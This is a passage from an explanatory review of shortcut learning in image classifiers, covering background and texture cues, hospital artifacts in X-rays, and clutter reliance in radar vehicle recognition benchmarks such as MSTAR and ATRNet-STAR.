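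Bersch and colleagues found the same decline in CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, so learning from language had not removed the reliance on background. The effect varied by scene. Natural landscapes mostly lowered accuracy for unrelated objects, while some human surroundings, such as rooms and streets, raised it. The researchers suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

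### Pictures without the object

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, hid the object in a different way and examined the network's predictions for separate parts of the picture. Many classifiers reduce a picture to a coarse grid, often seven cells by seven, with a list of features for each cell. They average these lists and use the result to score the labels. Because the scoring step is linear, scoring each cell separately and then averaging the scores gives the same result. For a picture with *N* cells, where *zᵢ* is the score for "basketball" in cell *i*, the overall "basketball" score is (*z*₁ + … + *z_N*)/*N*. The separate scores therefore show which label each cell supports.

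Karjauv covered the objects in ImageNet pictures with solid boxes and checked the cells outside the boxes. In 25 to 38 percent of the pictures, depending on the network, the network still ranked the true label first in at least one of these cells. For basketballs, the figure was 96 percent in one network and 98 percent in another, probably because of the players and the court. It was equally high for bearskins, the tall fur caps worn by some guardsmen, whose uniforms remained in view.

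These percentages exaggerate the problem in two ways. First, the classifier's answer may differ from a single cell's, because the other 48 cells may outvote it. Second, the box itself can create the apparent evidence of a shortcut. Karjauv took a picture of a garden spider on its web and used an image generator to paint the spider out. The cells around the gap then correctly indicated "spider web". But when Karjauv put a solid box over the gap, some of them switched to "garden spider", even though the spider was already gone. Changing the colour of the box made no difference. This was one picture, but anyone who had tested only with boxes would have concluded that the network was recognising the spider by its web.

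In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks on each of eight collections of plant pictures. They tested the networks on squares 20 pixels wide, cut from the corners and centre of each test picture and enlarged to full size. Most of these squares show soil, sky or a stretch of leaves. On WeedCrop, which has two labels, average accuracy fell only from 92.2 percent on whole pictures to 91.1 percent on the squares. On DeepWeeds, which has nine labels, it fell from 68.1 to 51.7 percent, still far above the 11.1 percent expected from guessing.

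The DeepWeeds result mostly disappeared when the researchers gave every label the same number of test pictures. Accuracy on the squares fell to about the level of guessing. The networks had probably been giving most squares the same few common labels, which raises accuracy when those labels are also common in the test set. Two of the four networks did something similar on WeedCrop. In the balanced test, their accuracy was 50 percent, and their precision (the share of correct answers among those giving a particular label) averaged 25 percent across the two labels. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets exactly these scores, because its precision is 50 percent for the label it uses and counts as zero for the one it never uses.

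OpenSprayer, a collection of weed pictures taken from a spraying platform, is the strongest case. The networks scored 93.4 percent on whole pictures and 70.2 percent on the squares, where guessing gives 50 percent, and all four stayed above chance after balancing. However, a square may contain part of a weed. The squares were nearly useless for two other collections, one of 102 kinds of flower and one of diseased leaves photographed in the field.

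In PlantVillage, a collection of leaves photographed against plain backgrounds in controlled conditions, the background contains much more information about the label than trained networks appear to use. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) reports that an earlier model given only eight background pixels from each picture reached 49 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 2.6 percent. Networks trained on whole pictures from a version with fewer labels averaged only 12.9 percent on 20-pixel squares of background enlarged elevenfold, where guessing would give 6.7 percent. These networks may have ignored most of the information in the background, but the low score is only weak evidence of this because the enlarged squares look like nothing in the training set.

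### Elephant skin on a cat

Texture, unlike background, belongs to the object. By 2018 there were two reasons to suspect that networks depended on texture more than people do. Networks could still classify pictures that kept an object's texture but not its overall shape, and they were bad at recognising sketches, which have shape but almost no texture. But sketches also differ from photographs in other ways, so networks may have done badly on them simply because they were an unfamiliar kind of picture.

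Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the fine surface patterns of another while keeping the first picture's outlines, to produce 1,280 hybrids from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures. Four standard networks had classified all the source pictures correctly. Human volunteers saw each hybrid for three tenths of a second and chose one of 16 categories.

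When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9 percent of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 57 and 83 percent of the time. ResNet-50's first choice for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. When a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified the hybrids, 81 percent of its answers that matched either the shape or the texture matched the shape, up from 22 percent for the normal network. It was also more accurate than the normal network under almost every distortion they tried, except blurring. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures and was not an unavoidable result of the network's design.

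Relying on texture fits the definition of a shortcut because the normal network's rule worked on ordinary ImageNet pictures but mostly failed on the repainted ones. The network included the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9 percent of ordinary pictures, but for only 16.4 percent of repainted ones. A network trained on repainted pictures reached 82.6 percent on ordinary ones, so whatever it had learned about shape worked in both conditions. A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet without learning much about shape. A modified ResNet-50 that processed only patches of nine by nine pixels, and so could not use how the parts of an object fit together, still reached 70.0 percent on the same measure.

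Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, so relying on it does no harm in a program that sorts safari photographs. The skin becomes a shortcut if the program must also recognise statues or drawings of elephants.

### Conflict images and their critics

The cat with elephant skin became the standard illustration of how networks differ from people, and researchers have tested many later networks on the same hybrids. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that networks rely more on texture than on shape. They point out that style transfer, the method used to make the hybrids, copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also covers the background, so the texture fills a much larger area than the shape. The human volunteers answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which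 may have nudged them towards shape.

An earlier experiment supports the point about area. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) started with hybrids on a white background and gradually faded the textured background back in. The more of the background was visible, the more often ResNet-50 classified the image by its texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the hybrids are hard to recognise. People agreed fairly well about the shape but poorly about the texture. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet labels instead of a short list, their first choice matched the shape in 4 percent of cases and the texture in 21 percent. They still favoured texture by about five to one, but only among the quarter of answers that matched either cue.

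Kim and colleagues also object to reporting the preference for shape over texture as a ratio. A network that gets the shape right in 8 percent of hybrids and the texture in 2 percent has the same ratio as one that scores 80 and 20, although the second recognises each ten times as often. A network could also raise its "shape bias" by becoming worse at recognising texture.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than setting cues against each other, and recorded how much accuracy remained. They weakened texture by smoothing out fine detail with a filter that keeps strong edges, and shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the whole outline but leaves many parts recognisable, while a six-by-six grid destroys the parts too. The table gives accuracy as a share of what each viewer achieved on the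 original pictures.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% |

By this measure, the ResNet-50 with basic training depended mainly on the shapes of parts, such as an ear or a wheel, and much less on texture. Better training removed much of that dependence without changing the network's design. CLIP's results were closest to those of humans. CLIP was as sensitive as other networks to an unrelated background in the other experiment, but that experiment tested a different cue, and a network can improve on one cue without improving on the other.

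Conflict images measure which cue prevails when two disagree, while suppression measures how much the network needs a cue when the others remain. The two designs can therefore give opposite results for the same network without either being wrong. Suppose a network gives texture twice as much weight as shape when it chooses a label. In an ordinary photograph, both cues suggest the same label, so if a researcher removes either one, the other still produces the right answer, and the suppression test shows no loss. On a conflict image, where the cues suggest different labels, the network always chooses the one that matches the texture.

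It is hard to tell when suppression has weakened two cues equally. In Burgert and colleagues' own checks on their filters, smoothing left about half of the texture, but the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling may therefore only mean that shuffling did more damage. Shuffling also introduces artificial edges. In addition, the researchers chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had been especially confident about them.

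Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to measure damage to texture and damage to shape on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the categories, using *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is 1 − *J*(altered)/*J*(original), which is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. They compared blurring, which weakens texture, with warping, which weakens shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture.

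This result is also inconclusive. Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the scale, replacing shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with ordinary blur. Ordinary blur also softens outlines. In a check of one setting, it reduced their two measures of shape to 79 and 57 percent of their original values, so the loss of shape may explain some of the drop in accuracy under blurring. The hand-designed measurements may also miss information that a network uses.

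These criticisms weaken the conclusion drawn from the original observation more than the observation itself. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet do tend to classify the 2018 hybrid images by texture, partly because those images contain so much of it. For now, the answer to whether the networks need texture more than shape in ordinary photographs depends on how researchers remove each one.

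The subject of the pictures also matters. When Burgert and colleagues applied the same alterations to other fields, smoothing did the most harm to networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures, and removing colour particularly harmed several trained on medical ones. Relying on texture or colour need not be a fault, because farmland and housing estates differ from the air largely in their texture, and pathologists also go by the colour of a stained slide.

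### Hospitals and scanners

Medical images can contain cues unrelated to the patient's body. Dalal and colleagues recount a well-known case in which convolutional networks could identify with almost perfect accuracy which hospital had produced a chest X-ray. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital's identity influenced the networks' predictions of pneumonia.

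Recognising the hospital could raise a network's score considerably. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 20 at the second. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every X-ray from the first a higher score. Medical studies often measure how well a system ranks patients by picking one sick and one healthy person at random and calculating how often the sick one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Here the sick person comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second in 55 percent of pairs, and both come from the same hospital in 43 percent. The result is 0.55 + ½ × 0.43, or about 0.76, a respectable score even though the network has learned nothing about lungs. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the result is 0.5, no better than chance. Reporting results separately for each hospital would expose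 this shortcut, and requires only a record of where each picture came from.

Classifiers built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays also relied on features that happened to accompany the diagnosis instead of on disease in the lungs, and they did poorly at other hospitals. Dalal and colleagues also describe an experiment on thirteen collections of cancer slides, in which networks reached up to 93 percent accuracy when classifying regions with no clinical content. As with DeepWeeds, this accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

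In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) list further cues that earlier researchers found in medical images, including chest drains, text printed on X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, among other conditions. Like surgical ink, it results from a decision a doctor has already made, so a network that relies on drains may miss untreated patients.

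Some shortcuts are harder to see than a drain. Networks can tell a patient's sex and race from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. If the disease is more common in one sex in the training data, a network can use traces of sex in the scan as a shortcut, and nobody would notice by looking through the images. Seeing which part of the brain the network relied on is also of little use if that part looks the same to a doctor in men and women.

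Achara and colleagues deal with this by comparing three networks. The first is the suspect network, the second learned the same diagnosis from data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, and the third learned to predict the patient's sex. They divide the images into regions and rank these by their importance to each network. If the suspect network's ranking shifts away from the second's and towards the third's, it is probably using the same traces as the network that predicts sex. They tested the method on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs, and photographs of celebrities classified by hair colour. Its scores varied with how strongly sex and label were linked in the training data. The method doesn't require anyone to see the cue, but somebody must still think of sex as a possible problem and have it on record for every patient. The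 evidence is also correlational, and two networks could use the same region for different reasons.

There is less evidence about the newest general-purpose models. CLIP is sensitive to backgrounds, and coloured dots changed OpenFlamingo's judgement of skin lesions, which shows that a model that answers questions in words can also rely on an irrelevant mark. Neither result shows how often the much larger models that people now use every day make such errors.

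### How the shortcuts came to light

Most of the cases with firm numbers come from interventions, in which researchers changed a cue and recorded how the classifier's answers changed. This is partly because researchers tested the cues that occurred to them. Backgrounds, textures and ink are easy to see and fairly easy to alter, and in each case somebody suspected the cue before designing the experiment. The camera trap failure could be found without suspecting a cue, since images from any new site would have exposed it, but the new data left the cause uncertain. The heat map that revealed the bubbles around Dietterich's insects did point to the cause, but no figure survives for how much harm the bubbles did. Inspecting the data by eye has mostly produced anecdotes, such as Minsky's about the notes in the Bach scores. Nobody needed to work out how the network computed its answer in any of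 the cases in the table.

| Cue | Effect on accuracy | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Site of a camera trap (Beery and colleagues) | 81% at familiar sites, 59% at new ones | New data |
| Background of the wrong class (Xiao and colleagues) | Down 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet | Intervention |
| Background unrelated to the object (Bersch and colleagues) | Down 9 to 19 points | Intervention |
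| Texture replaced by that of a painting (Geirhos and colleagues) | 93% to 16%, counting the first five guesses | Intervention |
| Texture smoothed (Burgert and colleagues) | Down by a fifth for a basic ResNet-50 | Intervention |
| Surgical ink on skin | False alarms up from 17 to 58 among 107 moles | Intervention |
| Bubbles around insects | No figure | Heat map |

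## Radar recognition of military vehicles

The closest documented counterpart to the tank story involves MSTAR, the standard public collection of radar images for recognising military vehicles. The images show tanks and other vehicles on grass, and since 2004 researchers have repeatedly found that a classifier can score well on them by using the grass.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images from an aircraft or satellite by sending out microwaves and recording the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A longer antenna gives a sharper image, and SAR imitates a very long one by combining the echoes it receives at successive points along its flight path. Each pixel shows how strongly a small patch of the scene reflected the signal. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where the beam cannot reach. The echoes from the surrounding ground,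 called clutter, look like grey speckle. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues remark in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person cannot tell one type of vehicle from another in such images. Someone looking through them would therefore be unlikely to spot a suspicious difference in the ground.

### Ten vehicles on grass

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced the MSTAR set of radar images in the 1990s. The usual version contains ten vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 percent right.

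In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the MSTAR benchmark saturated but report that more than half of the studies in the field still use it. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still calls it challenging.

The ground hardly changes between the two halves of the data, although the difference of two degrees makes the test look like a change of conditions. MSTAR covers three areas of grassland, but according to Liu and colleagues, most of the public images come from a single location. If each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grass, the patch would identify the vehicle in both halves, much as the weather identified the tanks in the story. Grass reflects radar differently depending on its height, density and wetness. Nobody outside the project can check how the patches came to differ, because the relevant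 details of the collection are not public.

### The first warnings

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the evidence to two papers, by Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004 and by Schumacher and Schiller in 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored highly on MSTAR by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and they warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. The problem was therefore known years before the convolutional networks that now score 99 percent became popular in radar recognition.

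Shaya describes two studies from 2018 that extended the finding to such networks. Zhou and colleagues trained one on clutter alone, and it classified more than 40 percent of the images correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. Heiligers and Huizing made heat maps for a network with an accuracy of 97.6 percent. For six of the ten vehicles, the maps indicated that it relied on clutter. Clutter wasn't necessary for similar accuracy, since Heiligers and Huizing got 97.2 percent using only the vehicle's pixels. They got 77.0 percent using only its shadow.

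### Blacking out the clutter

In 2020, Belloni and colleagues tested reliance more directly. They took a trained network that was 98 percent accurate, blacked out parts of the test images and recorded how its answers changed. They used an existing set of outlines to identify which pixels belonged to the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter.

| Parts left visible | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
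| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Hiding the clutter lowered accuracy to 33 percent, almost as low as hiding the vehicle did. This suggests that the network relied on both, although some of the drop may be a reaction to the black background, which no training image had. The solid boxes that Karjauv put over the spider may have had a similar effect.

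The scores for individual vehicles suggest that the network favoured certain answers when part of the image was hidden. When only the vehicle was visible, the network recognised 99 percent of the images of the ZSU, an air-defence vehicle, and 88 percent of those of the bulldozer, but no more than 36 percent for any other type. Belloni and colleagues conclude that the network judges the ZSU by the vehicle alone, but a network that answered "ZSU" to most images with a black surround would produce similar scores. They suggest a similar explanation for the ZIL truck, which the network recognised in 97 percent of its images when only clutter was visible. The network may choose the ZIL, they say, when it is uncertain.

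However, a default answer of "ZIL" cannot explain the network's results for the BTR-70, an armoured carrier. The network recognised 70 percent of the BTR-70 images when only the clutter was visible, but only 5 percent when the clutter was hidden. For this vehicle, at least, it relied largely on the background clutter.

Belloni and colleagues also slid a small black square across the images and mapped how often the network still classified them correctly. For the T-72 and several other vehicles, covering the turret area lowered accuracy the most. For two carriers, the BTR-70 and BRDM-2, covering part of the vehicle lowered accuracy less than covering part of its surroundings. A second network, trained without randomly shifting the images, scored 95.5 percent on the ordinary test and seemed to rely on the background for more of the vehicles.

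Clutter may also contain some legitimate information. A radar signal can bounce between the vehicle and the ground before it returns, which leaves traces of the vehicle's structure in the surrounding pixels. A network that used these traces would be responding to the vehicle, although the mask counts them as background.

### Dividing the credit

The table above has another awkward feature, which is that the effect of a region depends on what else is visible. Revealing the clutter adds 65 percentage points if the vehicle and shadow are already visible, but only 11 if the shadow alone is. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, summarise such effects with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the three regions of the image. The credit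 for region *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*R*|! (|*N*| − |*R*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] × [*v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*)]

In this formula, *N* is the set of all regions, and the sum runs over every set *R* of regions that does not include *i*. |*R*| is the number of regions in *R*, and *v*(*R*) is the network's score when only those regions are visible. The second bracket is the gain from revealing region *i* when *R* is already visible. The first bracket weights that gain by the probability that exactly the regions in *R* come before *i* if the regions appear one at a time in random order. With three regions, the weight is ⅓ when *R* is empty or contains both other regions, and ⅙ when it contains only one of them.

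A network gives the same answer to every completely black image, so with ten types of vehicle it gets about 10 percent right. Using that figure and Belloni's averages, the credit for clutter is ⅓(23 − 10) + ⅙(65 − 34) + ⅙(27 − 16) + ⅓(98 − 33), or 33 points. The same calculation gives the vehicle 41.5 points and the shadow 13.5. The three add up to 88, the difference between 98 and 10, so clutter's share is 37.5 percent.

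Li and colleagues used the network's raw score for the correct vehicle instead of accuracy, and they replaced the hidden regions with faint random noise because black resembles a shadow. Across eight networks, clutter's share of the credit ranged from 27 to 50 percent, and in four of them it exceeded the vehicle's. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also had the largest share for clutter, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the network that depended most on clutter. In one network, clutter's share rose early in training, similar to how the network trained on digits learned their colour before their shape.

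Li and colleagues also identified part of the cue. They calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio, 20 log₁₀(*m*ᵥ/*m*𝒸), where *m*ᵥ is the average brightness of the vehicle and *m*𝒸 that of the clutter. The ratio varied between vehicle types in a similar way in the training and test images, so a network could use it to narrow down the type. They then rescaled the clutter at random so that the ratio always fell between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the vehicle 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the clutter. This reduced the credit for clutter, but networks with many adjustable connections still used the clutter. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks had memorised its texture, which the rescaling does not alter.

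The Shapley value divides credit among the regions consistently, but masking is still a problem. Seven of the eight combinations leave out at least one region, which produces a kind of image that wasn't in the network's training data, and each region's share of the credit depends on what fills the masked areas.

### Training without the vehicle

Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of mask, so that no network was tested on an unfamiliar kind of image. All the networks used ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional design, and were pretrained on photographs. Each result is the average of three training runs. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image, which hid the vehicle and left a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified 73.3 percent of the vehicles correctly.

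This result also counts against the objection about signals bouncing off the vehicle. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, put the size of an MSTAR vehicle at roughly 40 by 40 pixels, so the frame begins nearly 30 pixels beyond the vehicle's edge. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.9 percent, with a smaller blank of 64 by 64 pixels. If the information came from reflections close to the vehicle, the larger blank should have removed much more of it. A small network trained from scratch still reached 39.9 percent with a frame only 8 pixels wide.

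Shaya's networks scored 73.3 percent on clutter alone, while Belloni's scored only 23 percent, partly because the experiments measure different things. Shaya's networks were trained only on clutter, so their score shows that clutter was available as a cue, but not that a network trained on whole images uses it. Belloni's masks test what one trained network depends on, but the masked images don't look like ordinary radar images. The best evidence that networks rely on clutter in MSTAR would come from replacing it with other, equally realistic clutter. Shaya cites such a test by Geng and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

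Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR partly to replace MSTAR and its uniform background. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes, taken at four angles between 15 and 60 degrees. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

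The variety did not remove the shortcut cue. With an 80 by 80 pixel square around the vehicle blanked out, a network reached 63.3 percent accuracy on the standard test, where guessing would give 2.5 percent. The vehicle is not always in the middle of these images, so the position of the blank square might have helped the network identify the vehicle. Shaya therefore trained another network on the square's position alone. It scored 5.2 percent, so position explains little of the result.

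The way the benchmark splits its images probably explains more. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that a random split would put them in both the training and test sets. But the official standard test splits the images randomly, with 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. A test image of a van in a factory yard is therefore likely to have a near-duplicate in the training set, showing the same yard.

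Some of the background may also have been shadow. A truck 3 metres tall, seen from 15 degrees above the horizontal, casts a shadow 3/tan 15° long, or about 11 metres. That is roughly 80 pixels at the resolution of ATRNet-STAR, but the blanked-out area reaches only 40 pixels from its centre, so the end of a long shadow would remain visible and give some information about the vehicle's height.

### New scenes

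A second official test in ATRNet-STAR changes the scene between training and testing. Networks train on 19,584 images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then classify 77,791 images from a factory, a city and a woodland. Shaya's results for ConvNeXt show how the background's effect differs between the two kinds of test. "Vehicle visible" means that the network was given only a square around the vehicle.

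| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle visible | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, standard test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the two training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The accuracy of the network that saw only background fell from 75.6 to 6.9 percent, close to the accuracy achievable from the position of the blank alone. The information it used was therefore specific to the scenes it was trained on. Shadows are unlikely to have supplied most of that information, because a vehicle's shadow should remain at least partly useful in a new place.

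The comparison between 22.8 and 30.8 percent adds evidence of reliance on the surroundings that neither Belloni's masks nor the standard test could provide. If the network trained on whole images had not used the surroundings, it should have done about as well in new scenes as the network trained only on the square. It did 8 points worse, and worse in all three scenes. Unfamiliar masks can't explain the gap, because each network was tested on the kind of input it had trained on. In familiar scenes, the surroundings had helped slightly.

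Shaya concludes that the background misleads the network. This is probably right, but it could happen in two ways. The network may have learned to associate a certain kind of ground with a certain van, which is a shortcut. Or the walls and trees in the new scenes may confuse a network trained only on open ground, even without such an association. Testing the network on familiar vehicles pasted onto the ground from other familiar vehicles' images would distinguish the two.

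The shortcut may also be a small part of the failure. Accuracy on whole images fell by 74 points when the scene changed, and removing the surroundings recovered only 8 of them. But the square left around the vehicle is still mostly ground. The median vehicle outline is 45 by 45 pixels, about a third of the square, so the network given only the square could also have learned from clutter. Buildings and trees can also hide parts of a vehicle or add echoes to it, which would lower the accuracy even of a classifier that used only the vehicle. The experiment shows that the background reduces accuracy in new scenes, but not how much of the 74-point drop it causes.

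Dong and colleagues report that, even within MSTAR, two older networks trained on the central part of each image became less accurate as that part was enlarged to include more of the background. Shaya's ConvNeXt shows no such decline, with 99.1 percent accuracy on whole images and 98.5 percent on the square around the vehicle, so the effect may depend on the network.

### Networks trained on more radar images

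A natural remedy is to train a network on many more radar images before it sees any labels. SARATR-X is a foundation model of this kind, meaning a network trained on a large general collection and later adapted to particular tasks. It learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them. Shaya adapted it to the same tests, and on whole images it scored almost the same as ConvNeXt: 99.1 percent for both on MSTAR, and 91.3 against 90.8 percent on the standard ATRNet-STAR test. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt, by 6 points on MSTAR and 4 on ATRNet-STAR.

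This shows only that SARATR-X extracts more from the background when given nothing else, though Shaya describes it as greater reliance on the background. The change of scene weakly supports that stronger claim, because showing only the vehicle's square raised SARATR-X's score from 16.8 to 26.1 percent, a slightly larger gain than ConvNeXt's. One possible reason for the difference is that filling in missing pieces of terrain teaches a network a great deal about terrain, though Shaya did not test this. The ordinary scores did not reveal the difference.

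Later models have scored higher on new scenes, but with an advantage that complicates the comparison. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025), of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, adapted several models that reached about 99 percent on the standard test. Those that had not been trained on ATRNet-STAR before this adaptation scored at best 21.6 to 27.1 percent on new scenes. Another reached 47.6 percent after also being trained on unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images. Inkawhich acknowledges that these included images from the tests, and argues that this is fair if a user would also have unlabelled images of the area. An air force that has been photographing an area for months might well have them, but one sending a weapon somewhere new would not.

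The highest score so far on the scene test, 48.3 percent, comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*. They state that they kept test images out of the unlabelled training data. But that data includes all 68,091 images of the standard training set, and only 19,584 images in the whole collection come from the scene test's two training scenes, so at least 48,507 of the unlabelled images must show the scenes on which the model was later tested. Even so, the model got more than half of the answers wrong, and was right only 35 percent of the time in woodland. It scored above 96 percent when the radar's frequency band or polarisation (the orientation of its waves) changed, and 71 percent when the viewing angle did. Wu and colleagues call the change of scene the largest remaining source of error.

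### New viewing angles

A vehicle's appearance is less stable in radar than in a photograph. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that a fairly small change of direction or viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes. A classifier that ignored the background could therefore still fail on a vehicle seen from a new angle.

Shaya measured how accuracy on ATRNet-STAR depends on the training angles, using the same number of training images in every case. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Adding more angles without adding images did not improve accuracy.

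Shaya found a different shortcut in another experiment. He trained networks on images of all 40 vehicles from 15 degrees, but included images from 60 degrees for only 30 of them. When tested on the other ten vehicles from 60 degrees, the networks identified 9.0 percent of the images correctly. Networks trained without any 60-degree images identified 22.4 percent, so adding such images of the other vehicles made recognition of these ten worse. The networks assigned 89.5 percent of the test images to one of the 30 vehicles they had already seen from 60 degrees, compared with 75 percent expected from random guessing. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had learned to treat the look of a steep angle as a sign that the vehicle was one of those 30.

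This matters for a military user, who would compare new images with a library that has gaps. On the 30 vehicles with complete data, the networks were right 69 percent of the time at 60 degrees, so they would seem fairly accurate at that angle, but a gap in the library would lead them to name the wrong vehicle. Shaya suggests a precaution that doesn't require a better network. Because the radar's angle is always known, the system can check how far it is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate vehicle and pass doubtful cases to an analyst.

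### Reports from the field

Two public reports from the early 2020s describe military systems that failed when conditions changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news article, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force on a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program performed well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. When it searched for several missiles in data from a second sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data.

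A loss of this size fits Shaya's results for large changes of angle. But the sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, and Simpson did not say what the program had been responding to. The program might have used a shortcut, or it might have learned what a missile looks like from the side without being trained on views from above.

The second report concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding targets in images and other data. According to *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent news item citing Bloomberg, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. Snow changes the ground, so a classifier that had learned to associate tanks with mud or grass would do badly in it. But snow also covers tanks and hides their outlines, and the report gives no figure for soldiers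 in snow. If their accuracy also fell by half, the pictures were harder to classify. If it stayed near 84 percent, the tanks were still recognisable and Maven failed to use something that people could see, but the result would not show which cue it had used instead.

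## Tests designed to expose shortcuts

Testers can look for the cause of a drop in accuracy like Maven's in snow by collecting the test images differently, scoring groups of images separately, or changing one cue and measuring the effect. These designs differ mainly in what testers have to know in advance.

### New sites, cameras and seasons

The simplest test scores the trained classifier on labelled images from another site, camera or season. The tester has to know the conditions in which people will use the classifier, but does not need to suspect a particular cue. Such tests exposed the falls in scores from 81 to 59 percent at new camera-trap sites and from 97 to 23 percent for a radar classifier on new scenes.

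A new dataset may share the old shortcut, however. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from ImageNet's pictures of cartons. Many of the training pictures have a faint watermark in Chinese characters, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton pictures in the standard test set has one, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48 percent of them, against 76 percent of pictures overall. A tester who wanted more data might have used LAION, a collection of up to two billion web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP. But many of LAION's carton pictures have watermarks too, so a model that relied on the watermark would have scored better on a test set drawn from it. Size is therefore a poor guide when choosing new data. A few hundred photographs taken in a warehouse would have been a better test, because they would have had no watermarks.

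### Accuracy by subgroup

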